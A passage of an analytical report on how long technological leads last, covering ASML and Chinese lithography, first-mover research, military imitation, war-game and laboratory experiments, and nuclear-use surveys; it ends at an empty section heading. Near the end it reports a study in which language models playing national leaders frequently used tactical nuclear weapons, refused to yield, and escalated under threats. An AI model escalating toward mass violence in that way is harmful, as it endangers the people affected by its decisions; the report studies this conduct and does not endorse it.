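Governments restrict ASML more directly. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to stop sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML has never sold one there. ASML needs export licences under Dutch, American and other laws for EUV machines and some DUV machines, and it acknowledges in its annual report that it does not control who gets them. American influence comes partly from the EUV machine's origins. ASML's *Making EUV* mentions early research in American as well as Dutch laboratories, and Cymer still makes the light sources in California.

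The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in late 2026, would go further. It would push American allies to adopt the same export rules as the United States or face American restrictions, and would stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said in November that his country "will not be dictated to". In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress to let ASML keep selling its products (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

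ASML can absorb the loss of Chinese sales for now. China accounted for 36% of its sales in 2024 and 29% in 2025, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026. Yet because of demand for AI chips, ASML made a net profit of €5 billion on sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about 43%. Its market power lets it earn a great deal from the customers it is allowed to serve, but it does not choose who those customers are.

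### China's attempts to catch up

Export controls gave China a reason to enter a race that Nikon and Canon had left. An inferior EUV machine would be a commercial failure for a company, but a state that cannot buy the best machine may still badly want the inferior one, just as a state that loses an arms race still wants the weapon.

In December 2025, Reuters revealed a secret project in Shenzhen in a report that Daily Sabah published as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had helped finish a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It was much larger and cruder than ASML's machines and used parts from old ones. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, largely because the team could not match ZEISS's optics. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought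 2030 was more realistic.

China built its first prototype about 24 years after ASML did, but it may catch up in much less time. ASML took 18 years to get from its prototype to chips on the market, and China hopes to make its first working chips three to five years after its own prototype. These milestones are not quite equivalent, because a machine can make a few working chips long before it is reliable enough for a factory. Still, China knows that the technology works, can take ASML's older machines apart, and can hire people who have built them. Westwick found that factory workers held much of the knowledge behind stealth aircraft, and China has tried to get this kind of knowledge by recruiting people who have it.

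News from 2026 suggests that a commercial machine is still a long way off. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. The prototype produces 15 watts, about a seventeenth of the 250 watts that the industry long treated as the minimum for a factory. For *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) consulted experts who doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. They think such announcements are meant to attract funding and persuade the United States that its controls are futile. The Shenzhen project is harder to dismiss as publicity, since China tried to keep it secret.

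China is closer in the older technology. In July 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai began mass-producing DUV machines with water under the lens, according to a Reuters source in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company planned to make about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027. These machines need more testing and are much worse than ASML's, but they would give Chinese chipmakers a fallback if the MATCH Act passed. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the act would speed up this work, as Zhang reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). Dassen has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, because Chinese chipmakers have little reason to buy a worse domestic machine while they can still get a better one from ASML.

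### Why market power did not become political control

A supplier's leverage over a customer depends on how much worse the customer's best alternative is and how long the product would take to replace. If a country would lose €2 billion a year without the product and need three years to find a substitute, it should give up no more than about €6 billion to keep it. To avoid that loss, a government might agree to a high price or a lenient regulation, but it would not hand over control of the country. Each threat to cut off supply also gives customers a reason to start work on a substitute, which shortens the supplier's lead.

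Ukraine had far more at stake in 2022, because losing Starlink could have meant losing territory, and it had no good substitute. A company's leverage was also greatest there. China launches its own rockets and would not let its army depend on an American network, so SpaceX's much larger lead in satellites gives it almost no leverage over the Chinese government. For chips, China's substitute is repeated DUV exposures, a slow and costly method that the Chinese company SMIC used to make fairly advanced phone chips for Huawei in 2023. The availability of substitutes therefore explains much of why leverage varies between countries.

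The profit motive explains why both companies sell so widely. ASML doesn't make chips, so a machine it kept would earn nothing. SpaceX keeps most of its launches for itself, but it has also launched satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, two of Starlink's competitors. These sales support Christiano's view that an innovator usually gains more by selling a technology than by keeping it to itself. But the profit motive alone doesn't explain why neither company took control of a state, since a company could sell its products and demand political concessions as part of the price.

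Dependence on partners strongly constrains ASML but constrains SpaceX much less, because SpaceX makes most of its own engines, rockets and satellites. If this dependence were the main reason companies don't dominate states, SpaceX should have come noticeably closer to doing so than ASML. Perhaps it did in Ukraine, when it chose where to provide a service, but it had no means of governing anyone there.

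The home state's authority best explains both. Governments license SpaceX's launches and ASML's exports, and their courts and police protect the companies' factories. A company that tried to use its lead against its own government would still depend on it to enforce contracts. The East India Company governed much of India, but unlike SpaceX and ASML, it had an army, with more than 200,000 men. Even so, the British government took over its territories in 1858.

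SpaceX and the government depend on each other, as Musk's quarrel with President Donald Trump in June 2025 showed. Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk said SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA needed to take astronauts to the space station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. But the government could prepare to need SpaceX less. Two months before the quarrel, the Space Force had divided its most important launches for the following years among SpaceX, Blue Origin and United Launch Alliance, even though SpaceX launched far more often than the other two.

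Kokotajlo suggested that a small group might take control of a state from within instead of defeating it. Musk came nearer to this than most business leaders. He spent more than $250 million on the 2024 American elections and then led a programme of cuts to the federal government. But his position depended on the president's support, and he lost most of his influence when they fell out. Much of his money came from the car maker Tesla, so his influence was only partly a result of SpaceX's lead.

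A company's lead may matter more once its home state and that state's allies decide to use it. The United States and the Netherlands have used ASML's monopoly to keep the best chip-making machines out of China for years, which ASML would be very unlikely to have done on its own. According to Reuters's sources, the export controls slowed China's progress and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. They did not stop China from making such chips with older machines, and they pushed it to start building its own machines.

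## Statistics on how long innovators stay ahead

SpaceX and ASML are well known partly because their leads lasted so long, so they are a poor guide to how long leads usually last. Economists and marketing researchers have instead studied dozens of products at a time. They generally find that competitors now arrive within a few years and that the first firm to sell a product often loses its lead. Some researchers who study weapons, however, think the most advanced ones have become harder to copy.

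### How soon competitors arrive

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long the first sellers of 46 major product innovations in the United States had the market to themselves. The average time before competitors entered fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

The wait fell roughly tenfold, equivalent to halving every 23 years. Agarwal and Gort think the main cause was that knowledge and skills began to move more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage. Growing markets also made entry easier.

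The 46 products are spread over a century, so each period's average rests on only a few of them, and one very long monopoly could raise it a lot. The averages also depend on which products are included and how they are grouped. For a related study, Agarwal (1998) left out DDT and cryogenic tanks because firms had stopped making them, and merged penicillin and streptomycin into a single category of antibiotics. Broad categories make leads look shorter, since a rival antibiotic counts as competition even if nobody else can make the original one.

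The series also stops in 1986, before the web. If the trend had continued, the wait would now be about nine months, but this is only an extrapolation. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012), a review of the field, cites a 2003 study by Vakratsas and colleagues, which found that followers entered faster in newer product categories but did not completely cancel the pioneer's advantage. *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant* (Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee, 2022) presents a mathematical model and adds no new products to the count. In the model, firms first rush to enter before their rivals, and later prefer to wait and learn from others.

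Competitors usually learn about an innovation well before they can sell their own version. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. The details of how it worked leaked out within about a year, though processes leaked more slowly than products. These figures are partly guesswork because firms cannot know exactly what their rivals have found out.

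In a 1981 study, Mansfield found that imitators could duplicate an innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer, and that they had copied 60% of patented innovations within four years. If the details leak in one year and copying often takes up to four, a firm's lead depends more on how long rivals need to build the product than on how long the firm can keep it secret. The comparison is rough because the samples differ.

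*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how fast ideas spread, and reports a typical lag of 3.3 years for science to pass from one firm to another and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's, probably because a citation appears only after the second firm has done some work with the idea.

### How often the first firm stays in front

Many early studies found that market pioneers, the first firms to sell a new kind of product, kept a large advantage for decades. Much of this research used PIMS, a database in which managers describe their own businesses. Pioneers in the database had an average market share of about 29%. But it left out firms that had failed, and 52% of the businesses in it called themselves pioneers, including several competitors in the same market.

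Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to avoid both problems by going back to what people wrote when each product was new, using 450 articles and 125 books. The method sometimes turned up forgotten leaders. The pioneer of restaurant franchising, for example, was Howard Johnson's rather than McDonald's. A financial magazine praised Howard Johnson's in the 1960s, when it was already the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants.

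Their main results cover 36 kinds of product, from sewing machines to video games. In 17 of these (47%), the pioneer had failed, meaning it no longer sold the product under its original brand name. Pioneers had an average market share of 10%, counting the failures as zero. The 19 survivors averaged about 19% (10% × 36/19), so a researcher who looked only at survivors would have found an advantage almost twice as large.

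This error, called survivorship bias, accounts for about half the difference between Golder and Tellis's 10% and the roughly 30% in earlier studies. They think the rest is probably due to successful latecomers whom people remember as pioneers. One earlier study treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter went on sale 14 years earlier.

Golder and Tellis also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest market share when sales of a new product began to grow quickly. These firms entered the market an average of 13 years after the pioneer. For products introduced since the Second World War, the average was five years.

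| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

Golder and Tellis attribute the early leaders' success to their willingness to spend heavily on building the market. This may be right, but the comparison is unfair to the pioneers because Golder and Tellis chose them by date and the early leaders by success. The second column leaves out firms that entered in the same years as the early leaders but never led, so there is again survivorship bias, here in favor of the early leaders.

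A fairer comparison is with the average entrant. Golder and Tellis looked at about 500 brands in 50 categories, an average of ten per category, so a brand picked at random would be the current leader about 10% of the time. Pioneers led 11% of the time, so by this rough measure being first made almost no difference. It probably helped a little, because many small brands failed without leaving any record, and including them would lower the average entrant's chances.

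The result also depends on how broadly one defines a market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines because 3M was selling a copier nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered *plain-paper* copying, which they consider a separate market. Golder and Tellis had already argued against such narrow categories in 1993, because they would let researchers call every leader a pioneer and make the theory impossible to disprove. Bostrom's table similarly depends on how one defines its milestones.

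Even with a well-chosen sample, it is hard to separate the effect of entering early from the effect of skill, because a skilled firm may enter first and succeed because of its skill. Franco, Sarkar and colleagues (2009) studied high-technology industries with several generations of products and found that early entry helped only technically strong pioneers. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of lithography, the industry that ASML now leads. The study found that toolmakers that were first with a new generation of machines did badly if other firms had not yet solved problems with the masks and light-sensitive coatings that the machines needed.

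### Entry and parity

A competitor that has entered a market may still be far behind. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry on Pioneer Market Share Advantages* (Huff and Robinson, 1994) provides the best evidence of this, from 34 categories of consumer goods that people buy often. The longer the pioneer had been alone in the market, the larger its later market share advantage. The second firm to enter needed more than two decades to eliminate this advantage, and later entrants were still behind.

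Golder and Tellis found much shorter leads. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer was the market leader for only five years. But Huff and Robinson included only surviving brands, so their figure of two decades applies to a pioneer that has already shown it can last, whereas Golder and Tellis's five years applies to one that has only just started selling.

Profit is another measure of a lead. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a 2003 study by Boulding and Christen, who found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that, because their long-run costs were higher. Boulding and Christen used PIMS data, so their sample also leaves out the failures. Depending on the measure, a typical modern commercial lead might last three or four years, five years, a dozen years, or more than twenty years.

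All these figures measure how long a firm stays ahead of its competitors, not how much power the lead gives it. A pioneer with 29% of the razor market has a good business but can't stop other firms from making razors.

### Money and organisation

Armed forces may take much longer than firms to adopt an innovation, because they may have to retrain thousands of people and change how they plan to fight. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on adoption capacity, the money and organisational change that an actor needs to use it. States that can't afford an innovation, or can't reorganise for it, look for alternatives such as an alliance with a state that has it.

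Horowitz tests the theory on battleships, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide terrorism. Three of the four show how its two parts can combine:

| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Most likely adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Rich states |
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Very few states |
| Suicide terrorism | Low | High | Young groups |

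Aircraft carriers need trained pilots and deck crews, escorts, and admirals who will plan battles around aircraft instead of heavy guns. In the Second World War only Britain, the United States and Japan had large carrier fleets. Suicide attacks cost very little, but a group has to find people willing to die and persuade its members that the attacks are legitimate. Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers adopted them while still young, but two older groups, the Irish Republican Army and the Basque group ETA, never did.

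The theory helps explain why Germany, which had excellent radar, took until 1944 to combine it with its fighters and guns. It also implies that a leader should expect a longer lead from an innovation that requires its users to reorganise than from one they can buy and use immediately.

Horowitz's evidence has weaknesses. Four innovations are a small sample, and he chose them for their importance. Only nine states have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after the first test, but this is a poor measure of how hard the weapons are to build. Germany and Japan could probably have built them but chose not to, partly because they had American protection. Organisational flexibility is also hard to measure. Horowitz uses the age of a terrorist group, assuming that older groups are more rigid. In an exchange published by the scholarly network H-Diplo, Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that group size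 would be a better measure.

### Why weapons may have become harder to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) also challenge the more basic assumption that the hardware is the easy part to copy. They quote several scholars who hold this view, including Horowitz, who wrote that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. Gilli and Gilli argue that this was roughly true around 1900 but no longer is, because weapons have become so complex.

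A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 of 2006 on 1.7 million and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with others, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. In most pairs, the two parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

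Complexity slows imitators in two ways. Foreign designs are of little use to a country without a very advanced industry. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that experienced people have it but have never written it down. The former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", a line Gilli and Gilli quote in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks.

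In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli explained why stolen blueprints are often less useful than expected. They may be out of date or leave out how to make a particular material. A small impurity in a turbine blade can destroy an engine. China had been working on advanced fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in ten years, yet its best engines still exploded in ground tests.

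Gilli and Gilli support the argument with two case studies. Germany had little experience of building warships as large as HMS *Dreadnought*, but it copied the ship quickly, and its first dreadnought entered service 34 months after Britain's. China struggled to match the F-22 stealth fighter, despite foreign investment, trade and a huge campaign of cyber espionage. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, almost twelve years after the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli still consider it inferior.

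Two cases cannot establish a trend over 150 years, and this pair may not be a fair comparison. Robert Farley, an American political scientist, took the argument seriously, writing in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (2019) that the first-mover advantage in military technology may be growing, contrary to what most scholars believed. But he pointed out that *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technology, whereas stealth required new research. If so, Germany may have caught up faster because *Dreadnought* was easier to copy than stealth, rather than because military technology in general was easier to copy at the time.

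Gilli and Gilli answer him in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019). They agree that some innovations are harder to copy than others from the same period, but say their theory is about change from one period to another. They also argue that the F-22 was itself largely a new combination of improved older technologies, including the F-117's stealth methods. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but a larger sample would be much more convincing, for example one covering how long rivals took to match the leading submarine, tank or aircraft engine in each decade.

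Farley also objects, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. He notes that governments restrict exports because technical barriers alone are not high enough. One of Gilli and Gilli's own examples supports him. They describe how Japan, whose navy consisted mostly of British-built ships in 1905, soon had larger and faster warships than Britain's. Japan learned partly by ordering the battle cruiser *Kongō* from a British shipyard and then building three more of the same class at home.

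Gilli and Gilli expect imitation to take a long time, but they don't think it is impossible. China has since made progress, and by 2021 it was fitting new J-20 fighters with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones.

### How both findings can be true

Agarwal and Gort's finding that competitors arrive quickly is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's finding that imitation is slow, partly because they measured different things. Agarwal and Gort measured the time until any competitor sold any version of a product, while Gilli and Gilli measured the time until a rival matched the performance of the world's best weapon. China ended the American monopoly on stealth fighters by the first standard when the J-20 entered service, but it had still not done so by the second when Gilli and Gilli wrote.

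A follower's delay also has three parts, the time it takes to learn what the leader has done, to build its own version, and to reorganise to use it. Better communications mainly shorten the learning time, while complexity lengthens the building time. Suppose a follower once needed five years to learn about an innovation and two to build it, and now needs only one year to learn about it. If building still takes two years, as it might for a kitchen appliance, the total falls from seven years to three. If building now takes fourteen years, as it might for a fighter jet, the total rises to fifteen.

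Firms can also shorten the building stage in ways that states often can't. They hire each other's engineers, buy parts from the same suppliers and license technology. A Chinese aircraft maker cannot openly recruit a whole design team from Lockheed, as an American competitor could.

The argument from complexity is weakest when a simpler weapon can serve the same purpose. In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli used drones as an example of exaggerated fears about the spread of technology, and said the debate about drone warfare had almost faded away. Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have used millions of cheap drones. Most are far simpler than the American drones that Gilli and Gilli had studied, but they have changed how both armies fight. The argument also applies poorly to software such as EternalBlue, which thieves could use without knowing how to build it.

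### What averages say about extreme leads

A decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme case, and averages are a poor guide to extremes. Among Golder and Tellis's 16 post-war products, the median pioneer led its market for five years, but the average was 12 because a few led for much longer. If pioneers had the same chance of losing their lead every year, an average of 12 years would imply a median of about eight, so the real leads were more uneven than a constant chance would produce.

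The estimated chance of a very long lead depends heavily on the curve fitted to the data. If leaders lost their leads at a constant rate, with a median lead of five years, about one lead in 1,000 would last fifty years. A lognormal curve, which allows for more extreme values and can match both the median and the average, gives about one in 25. The data cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth, because none of the 16 products had been on sale for fifty years.

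Small samples also cannot rule out rare events. Surely none of Agarwal and Gort's 46 innovations gave its owner a decisive advantage over the world, but if each had a 6% chance of doing so, there would still be about a 6% probability of seeing no such case among the 46. A 6% chance is implausibly high, because the world has produced hundreds of major innovations and no clear case of world domination. But even 500 innovations without such a case would be compatible with a chance of about one in 200.

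These calculations give every innovation the same chance of being decisive, and the commercial samples consist of products such as dishwashers and diet cola. In a market, courts and police stop the leader from destroying its competitors' factories. A state that is far enough ahead might bomb its rival's laboratories and so stay ahead for longer than studies of consumer goods would suggest. On the other hand, a state that is behind is less likely than a firm to drop out of the race, and it may start a preventive war. Commercial statistics are therefore more useful for estimating how fast knowledge spreads than how long a military lead would last.

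## Experiments and war games on races and restraint

History shows what leaders did with an advantage, but not what they would have done with a larger one or against a different rival. Experimenters can change one such condition at a time and see how people respond, but the stakes are small, the situations are simplified, and most of the subjects are students or members of the public.

### Laboratory patent races

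In Grossman and Shapiro's model of a patent race, the leader spends more than the follower, and firms spend the most when they are level near the finish. The economist Daniel Zizzo tested a similar model, by Harris and Vickers, in *Racing with uncertainty* (2001). Tied players invested more near the end, but possibly only because players in general invested more as they progressed. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind. The model also predicts that a widening gap will turn the race into something close to a monopoly, but this did not happen.

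Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, got results much closer to theory. Their 94 subjects in Montreal played 470 two-player races, in which the first to collect 16 points won a prize worth five Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could buy nothing, buy one point for 5 cents, or buy two points for 20 cents. If both players bought something, each also received a free point, to represent firms learning from each other's research.

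There was no luck in this race, so a player two points behind should have given up at once. The leader could then have bought just one point a round until the finish. The table compares this prediction with the average number of points players bought.

| Position at the start of a round | Theory, if any gap is at least two points | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
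| Ahead | 1 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order was as predicted, but followers kept going when they should have quit, and leaders worked harder than they would have needed to if their rivals had quit. Players who started ahead still won about 95% of the time.

Progress in Zizzo's race was partly random, so a follower who was slightly behind had more reason to think they could catch up. Luck can't fully explain the different results, because the model he tested also includes it and still predicts that leaders will invest more. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied races that continue from one prize to the next. In theory, small changes to the rules should determine whether competition lasts or one side becomes entrenched in the lead. In the experiment, the players' behaviour changed much less than predicted, and one side became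 entrenched in most versions.

Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could do their research jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. This fits Koubi's 1998 conclusion that states can agree to restrict weapons research only in its early stages.

On balance, these experiments support the idea that a lead in a commercial race tends to reinforce itself. They are a weaker guide to arms races, because losers in Montreal lost a dollar or two at most. Followers persisted too long even in the laboratory, so a threatened state would probably persist even longer.

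### Attacking before a lead fades

According to Fearon's theory, a declining leader may attack because it cannot trust its rival to honour a deal later. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested this with 72 students. In each round, a rising player offered a declining player a share of $1. The declining player could accept the offer or start a "war", which cost each player 20 cents and gave the winner the whole dollar in that round and every later one. The declining player had a 70% chance of winning a war in the first round but only 30% in later rounds.

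Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue after each round, not the size of the shift in power. When that chance was 70%, Fearon's condition for war held, since 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.19 is far more than 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018, and the declining player should have rejected any offer. When the chance was 30%, the condition failed, and an offer of 73 cents should have prevented war.

| First offer, once players had some experience | Rejected when the game was likely to continue | Rejected when it was unlikely to continue |
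|---|---|---|
| Any offer | 63% | 51% |
| 70 cents or more | 61% | 35% |

The prospect of decline made people readier to fight. The difference for all offers is only weak evidence of this, but the difference for generous offers is very unlikely to be due to chance. Many people also fought when theory predicted peace, partly because their rivals offered an average of 63 cents instead of 73.

Tingley ran the game again with students in a game theory course. Those who played after a lecture on repeated games were about 9% more likely to reject the first offer than those who played before it. The margin of error includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that strategic training makes people more willing to start a preventive war.

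*Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) isolated the commitment problem in another set of laboratory games and found that it sharply increased conflict. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran the most thorough test, in *Preventive Wars*, with 470 students in Nanjing. Their game has two stages, each with 10 tokens to divide. A war at either stage is for all 20 tokens and normally costs each player 5 tokens. The declining player's chance of winning falls from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second.

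By attacking at once, the declining player can expect 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens. The rising player can hand over at most 10 tokens in the first stage, and has little reason to give anything in the second, so theory predicts war. Abbink and his colleagues then changed one feature at a time:

| Version of the game | Expected tokens from attacking at once | Prediction | Declining players who attacked at once |
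|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | War | 57% |
| Smaller shift in power (70% to 30%) | 9 | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player can make a binding promise | 11 | Peace | 44% |
| Players can chat for two minutes first | 11 | War | 29% |
| Same opponent in all 20 rounds | 11 | War | 37% |
| War costs 9 tokens each | 7 | Peace | 27% |
| War costs 1 token each | 15 | War | 72% |

Every change moved behaviour in the expected direction, but never as far as the all-or-nothing predictions. In the basic game, this was partly because attacking was worth only one token (about three US cents) more than the best possible offer. A player who disliked risk, or who thought 10 tokens out of 20 was fair, could easily give up the extra token.

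Letting players chat halved the number of attacks, although chat was not expected to matter because nothing they wrote was binding. Many pairs seem to have used it to agree on an equal split. Binding promises helped less, partly because rising players promised too little in 42% of cases. American and Soviet leaders could also talk to each other in the 1940s, but they had much less in common than two students from the same university.

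The cost of fighting made the biggest difference, as Bostrom and Powell would expect. When war cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10 in the first stage, only 8% of declining players attacked. When war cost 1 token, 65% attacked even after that offer. A decisive strategic advantage would greatly reduce its holder's losses from war, so of the seven versions, the one with the 1-token war comes closest to including such an advantage.

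Rivalry may also depend on whether the players expect to become richer or poorer. *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) describes a game of power rivalry in which conflict was most common when economic prospects were declining and least common when they were improving.

These experiments show that ordinary people understand the incentive to attack before a lead fades, and that they partly act on it. They show almost nothing about moral restraint, because the players in Nanjing were called Person A and Person B and went to war by clicking "reject". Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that a student who loses a few yuan is in a very different position from a government that could lose hundreds of millions of people.

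### What Americans think of nuclear strikes

Survey experiments ask people the moral question directly, although the respondents have nothing at stake. Many of them test the political scientist Nina Tannenwald's theory that a "nuclear taboo" has kept states from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains that if a taboo exists, people's sense that nuclear use is wrong should not change easily with the costs and benefits of that use.

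In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria, which the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear missiles. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose to about 39% when the conventional missiles had a 70% chance and to about 51% when they had a 45% chance.

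The aversion to nuclear weapons was therefore real but weak. Respondents who opposed using them seemed mainly worried about setting a precedent that would lead other countries to use them against the United States or its allies. This fear of consequences would matter least to a state with a decisive strategic advantage, because no other country could retaliate.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave participants a much harsher choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). According to Stanford News (2017), a representative sample of Americans in July 2015 read a fictional news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could either order an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city.

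About 67% of respondents preferred a conventional air attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to the invasion. About 56% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill the same number, and about 48% preferred one that would kill two million. Making the strike nuclear therefore reduced support by about 11 percentage points, and raising the death toll to two million reduced it by about 8 more.

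More people would have approved of the strikes than would have chosen them. In a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan put approval at 60% for the nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians and almost 60% (59% according to Washington Monthly) for the one that killed two million. Approval of the conventional attack was also at least 59%, according to War on the Rocks. At least one respondent in ten must have been willing to support a president who killed two million people, but would not have chosen to do it themselves.

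Later surveys suggest that these results were not a fluke. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel and found that Americans were not unusually hawkish. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online experiments, run since 2019, that used variations of the Iran story. Support for nuclear use was again substantial, but depended so much on context and the individual that the article warns against expecting leaders to behave predictably in a deep crisis.

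The invented stories are an obvious weakness. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) complain that they lack real political stakes, and built their own experiment around Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. The Iran story also makes bombing look unusually attractive, because Iran has started the war and, in the main versions, the only alternative is a very costly invasion. A leader considering using a nuclear monopoly in peacetime could use neither fact to justify it. American planners in 1949 also doubted that bombing would make the Soviet Union surrender.

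*Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, accepts that the surveys have produced an impressive body of evidence but argues that their theoretical problems limit what they can explain about why states have not used nuclear weapons. For example, a taboo could be strong among leaders but weak among voters, and no survey of the public can show how much Truman's moral objections to the bomb influenced him. The surveys do weaken the claim that voters would stop a president from using nuclear weapons, since many would probably support their use, at least in a war that the enemy had started.

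### War games with officials and AI researchers

War games can include people closer to power. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), by the political scientist Reid Pauly, examines the records of 26 games that American officials, officers and other experts played during the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. This contrasts with the surveys and suggests that leaders may be more cautious than the public. But the players may have been more careful because their colleagues and superiors could see what they did, and the scenarios were quite different from Sagan and Valentino's.

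The best-known game about an AI race is Intelligence Rising, in which participants play the leaders of governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. It reports that races tended to destabilise the simulated world and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

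These findings come from the facilitators' experience running the games, not from a controlled comparison. The designers also decided what AI could do and how dangerous it would be. If the rules make racing dangerous, races will tend to end badly, so the games cannot show how dangerous a real race would be. The games are better evidence about the players, who often saw the value of an agreement but still struggled to keep it. To find out whether a larger lead makes players more aggressive, researchers would have to run the same game many times with leads of different sizes.

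### Language models in crisis games

Language models make this kind of repetition easy. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same fictional US-China crisis to teams drawn from 214 national security experts and to language models simulating such teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive and changes to the scenario affected them strongly, so they are a risky substitute for human players.

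In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets rather than cities, in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. None of the models chose to give in, even when losing badly, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it knew the game had a fixed end, somewhat like a leader who is about to lose an opportunity.

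Payne's games are relevant to Bostrom's suggestion that an artificial agent might lack the inhibitions that hold people back, but they are not evidence about how human leaders would behave. The three models showed little sign of a nuclear taboo in a game where nobody could die. It is unknown whether they would show more in a real crisis, because a model, like a human player, may treat a fictional war as a contest to win. Newer models have since replaced all three.

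## Measured leads among AI developers

GPT-5.2, one of the models in Payne's crisis games, was among the best in the world when OpenAI released it in December 2025. Six months later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was about as capable, and let anyone download it. That is a lead of six months by the method Bostrom used for bombs and rockets. Other measures of the American lead in 2026 range from almost nothing to about nine months, and none covers unreleased models.

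### Three ways to measure a lead

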